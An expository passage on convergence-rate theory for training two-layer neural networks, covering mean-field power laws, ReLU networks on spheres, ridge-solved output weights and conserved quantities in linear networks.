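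D can be tiny compared with L if the error consists of very short waves. But such an error has a large R unless its amplitude is small, so a limit on R also limits how slow training can be. Hölder's inequality makes this precise. The power −2s in the loss lies between the powers in D and R, which gives

D ≥ (2L)^b R^(1−b), with b = 1 + (s − 1)/(γ + s).

If R stays bounded and the density stays away from zero, the loss satisfies dL/dt ≤ −cL^b for some c > 0. When b = 1 this would give exponential decay. Here b is above 1, and solving the inequality gives

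L(t) ≤ L(0)(1 + t/C)^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

The remaining, hard part of the proof is to bound R from above and the lowest density from below. For s > 1, the density can leave the range of its starting and target values, and moving neurons can squeeze a gentle wave into a sharp one. If the target is uniform, the linearised flow shrinks every wave, so R falls. If the target is uneven, the waves mix. Chizat and colleagues show that the damping of short waves offsets the worst of this mixing, so R grows at most in proportion to the loss in the linearised flow.

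In the full nonlinear flow, the loss falls quickly only if R stays bounded, and R stays bounded only if the loss falls quickly. A small initial loss resolves this circularity. Until R has doubled or the lowest density has dropped to α/2, the inequality for the loss holds, and the loss falls so fast that the total squeezing over all time is small (this uses the assumption γ > d/2). During this period R grows by at most half and the density stays at least ¾α, so neither threshold is ever reached.

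The exponent is the best possible for starting distributions with a given R. A single wave of frequency n and amplitude of order n^(−γ) has the same R for every n. At time t = (2πn)^(2s−2), the linearised flow has reduced the wave's amplitude only by a factor of e, and the loss is still of order t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

The earlier fixed-kernel power laws give the same exponent. In d dimensions, about |k|ᵈ waves have frequency below |k|. The n-th largest tangent-kernel eigenvalue therefore falls as n^(−ν) with ν = (2s − 2)/d, and the squared error beyond mode n falls as n^(−κ) with κ = 2(γ + s)/d. The ratio κ/ν is (γ + s)/(s − 1). So near a smooth solution, the kernel at that solution gives the correct exponent even though the neurons move and the kernel changes.

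Before this work, nobody had proved that the flow converges for s > 1, even when it starts nearby. Arbel and colleagues had proved a rate of 1/t in 2019, but only under the assumption that a suitable distance between the two distributions stays bounded throughout training. Chizat and colleagues note that nobody knew when this assumption holds.

### The rate for ReLU networks

The ReLU result is for inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional sphere, with d + 1 coordinates each, and neurons without bias terms. Because the ReLU is homogeneous, a neuron is described by the direction of its input weights, the sign of its output weight and its mass. The network is then two distributions of mass on the sphere, one for each sign. Chizat and colleagues keep only the positive one and assume that it is even, meaning that opposite directions carry equal mass. During training, the neurons move over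 the sphere and gain or lose mass.

On the sphere, spherical harmonics of degree k replace the waves. For even k, the eigenvalue of U falls as k^(−(d+3)), so the ReLU network behaves like the torus problem with

s = (d + 3)/2.

As before, the movement of neurons multiplies the eigenvalue by about k², so the tangent-kernel rates fall as k^(−(d+1)). Changes in the neurons' mass add a term without the k² factor, and this term matters little at high degree. On the circle, where d = 1, the rates follow the 1/k² law that already explained spectral bias. When d = 9 and k is large, an error of degree 2k lasts about a thousand times as long as one of degree k.

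If the starting density has γ square-integrable derivatives and the target density has γ + 1, the theorem gives

L(t) ≤ L(0)(1 + t/C)^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

For d = 1 and γ = 3, s is 2 and the exponent is (3 + 2)/(2 − 1) = 5. For d = 9 and γ = 6, s is 6 and the exponent is (6 + 6)/(6 − 1) = 2.4. The last column below assumes that training follows the power law and that t is much larger than C.

| d | s | γ | Exponent | Extra time for a thousandfold lower loss |
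|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 times |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 times |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 2.2 | 23 times |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 18 times |
| 99 | 51 | 50 | 2.02 | 31 times |

The exponent stays above 2 in every dimension. This does not contradict the speed limits of Wojtowytsch and E, because the theorem requires γ to be at least s − 1 and so demands a smoother density in higher dimensions. Chizat and colleagues also state the result in terms of the target function, which must have at least d + 3 square-integrable derivatives. For d = 9 that means 12 derivatives, while the negative result of Na and Yang, for inputs in a nine-dimensional cube, extends only to 4. A higher dimension therefore makes the theorem apply to fewer targets instead of lowering its exponent. The constant C may also depend strongly on d, and the theorem gives no value for it.

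### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires both densities to be positive everywhere, so it excludes solutions made of a few neurons, where almost all directions carry no mass. In the case it covers, the errors that shrink slowly are fine-scale variations in the density rather than surplus neurons.

The target function must be even. This is a mild restriction, because the only odd functions that ReLU networks without offsets can represent are linear. The target must also include a large enough constant, because all the output weights are positive. If the weights could take both signs, the network could represent every sufficiently smooth even function, but the solution would no longer be unique, because adding the same mass to the positive and negative distributions leaves the output unchanged. It would then be unclear which pair of distributions training should approach. Chizat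 and colleagues also assume that d is odd so that they can work with whole numbers of derivatives, but they do not expect this assumption to matter in practice.

A more important restriction is that the initial loss must be below a threshold δ, which depends on the dimension and on the smoothness and lowest values of the densities. Some such restriction may be unavoidable, because earlier work found ReLU networks with finitely many neurons that have bad local minima, where a small move in any direction raises the loss. For s = 1, however, such minima cannot exist, because Earnshaw's theorem from electrostatics rules out any stable arrangement of point charges.

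Chizat and colleagues ran simulations on the circle for the torus problem with s = 1 and s = 2 and for a ReLU network, and none got stuck away from a solution. For s = 1, the smoothness of the densities did not affect the exponential rate, while the lowest value of the target density limited it, as the theory predicts. For s = 2, every run converged, including those that started far from the solution. As they converged, the densities developed short waves and sometimes left the range of their starting and target values.

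In the ReLU experiment, an 800-neuron student network learned from an 800-neuron teacher whose neuron positions approximated a smooth density. The student started from a uniform density, so only the teacher's smoothness limited the predicted exponent. All runs converged, and the loss fell slightly faster than predicted. Letting the neurons change mass sped up early training but made little difference later. These runs support the exponents only for d = 1, where s is smallest and short waves decay fastest. In higher dimensions, traps could be more common and the threshold δ could matter more.

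### Solving for the output weights at every moment

A different training method can remove the slow modes. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, let the output weights learn infinitely faster than the other parameters. At every moment the output weights solve a ridge regression with penalty λ, and gradient flow only has to train the distribution ρ of the remaining parameters, the features. Up to a constant factor, the loss for ρ is

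⟨y, (K + 2λ)⁻¹ y⟩,

where y is the target function and K averages the product φ(x;θ)φ(x′;θ) over the neurons. K is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from training output weights of size 1.

The inverse changes the spectrum. Suppose that a teacher network produces the target, that its feature distribution is ρ*, and that no other combination of neurons gives the same function. As λ goes to zero, the loss approaches a constant plus a multiple of

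∫ (ρ*/ρ − 1)² ρ dθ,

which statisticians call the χ² divergence. The neuron kernel U has disappeared from this expression. For a uniform teacher on the circle with total output weight 1, let ρ = 1 + σ as before. The linearised flow is ∂σ/∂t = 2Δσ, and wave k decays at the rate

2(2π|k|)².

The inverse kernel cancels the factor (2π|k|)^(−2s), leaving only the squared frequency from movement. Short waves now decay fastest, as they do when heat spreads through a metal bar, and every rate is at least 8π² ≈ 79. Away from the uniform solution, the equation is an ultra-fast diffusion, in which neurons spread faster where they are sparser, so holes fill quickly. Barboni and colleagues use known results on such equations to prove that ρ converges exponentially to ρ*.

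For a fixed λ > 0 they prove only a power law. A calculation for the uniform teacher suggests why. If U depends only on the distance between neurons and has eigenvalue Uₖ for wave k, the rate for small λ is about

2(2π|k|)² Uₖ/(Uₖ + 2λ).

With Uₖ = (2π|k|)^(−4) and λ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 79 for k = 1, 245 for k = 10 and 2.5 for k = 100. The penalty has the same effect as damping in the Gauss-Newton method.

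Unlike the rates for ordinary training, the exponential rate measures how fast the distribution of features converges. When λ is zero, the output weights fit the target exactly throughout, so the output error is always zero. The output weights shrink as the features converge. Barboni and colleagues also divide the loss by λ, so one unit of their time corresponds to 1/λ units for the original loss. The method therefore shows that the slow modes come from the neuron kernel, but it does not make ordinary gradient descent faster.

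### Linear networks

In a two-layer network without an activation function, ordinary training converges exponentially from almost any start, even when the neurons have a continuous distribution. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, proved this with an explicit rate. Let each neuron have input weights w and output weights v, both vectors, and let the network's output be Px, where P is the average of vwᵀ. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the target is P*x, the error E = P* − P obeys

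dE/dt = −(EM + QE),

where M is the average of wwᵀ and Q the average of vvᵀ. As before, each tangent-kernel eigenvalue is the sum of an eigenvalue of M and an eigenvalue of Q. There are only as many of them as there are entries in P, however many neurons the network has. Exponential convergence fails only if the smallest of these sums approaches zero during training.

A conserved quantity prevents this. In the tiny network, with output abx and target x, the tangent-kernel eigenvalue S is the average of a² + b², and m is the average of ab. Gradient flow gives

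dm/dt = (1 − m)S,
dS/dt = 4(1 − m)m,

so S² − 4m² never changes. Call this constant g². Then S = √(g² + 4m²), which is at least g at every moment. If the neurons start evenly spread around the unit circle, g is 1, and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2t).

The constant g also shows which starting points can keep the network from reaching a solution. If all the neurons start at (1, −1), then S = 2 and m = −1, so g is zero. The neurons move towards (0, 0), where the eigenvalue vanishes, and the loss never falls below ½. If one neuron in a hundred starts at (1, 1) instead, S is still 2, but m is −0.98 and g is about 0.40. The network no longer gets stuck, because the eigenvalue only falls to 0.40 as m reaches zero, then rises to 2.04 at the solution.

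For larger networks, Zhang and Peyré define g from the covariance matrix of all the weights of a neuron and prove that it too stays constant. The excess loss then falls at least as fast as

exp(−2cgt),

where c is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. If all the weights start independently with mean 0 and variance σ², then g = 2σ² and the exponent is 4cσ²t. A positive g is guaranteed whenever the starting weights vary in every direction. If g is zero, training can fail from the outset. With two inputs and two outputs, for example, a network whose neurons ignore the second input and the second output can never learn to connect them.

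The result holds at finite width. With random initial weights, a number of neurons proportional to the rank of their covariance matrix is enough to keep most of g with high probability. This rank is at most the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. Zhang and Peyré also prove exponential convergence for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. For deep linear networks with skip connections, each layer has its own conserved quantity, but their proof also assumes that the layers' combined weights stay bounded during training.

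The rate depends on the inputs through c. If the input variances fall as a power law and the number of coordinates grows, c approaches zero and the guaranteed exponential rate disappears. Bordelon and colleagues found power-law loss curves for linear networks with inputs of this kind. A ReLU network on a continuous range of inputs has infinitely many modes even when the inputs vary equally in all directions.
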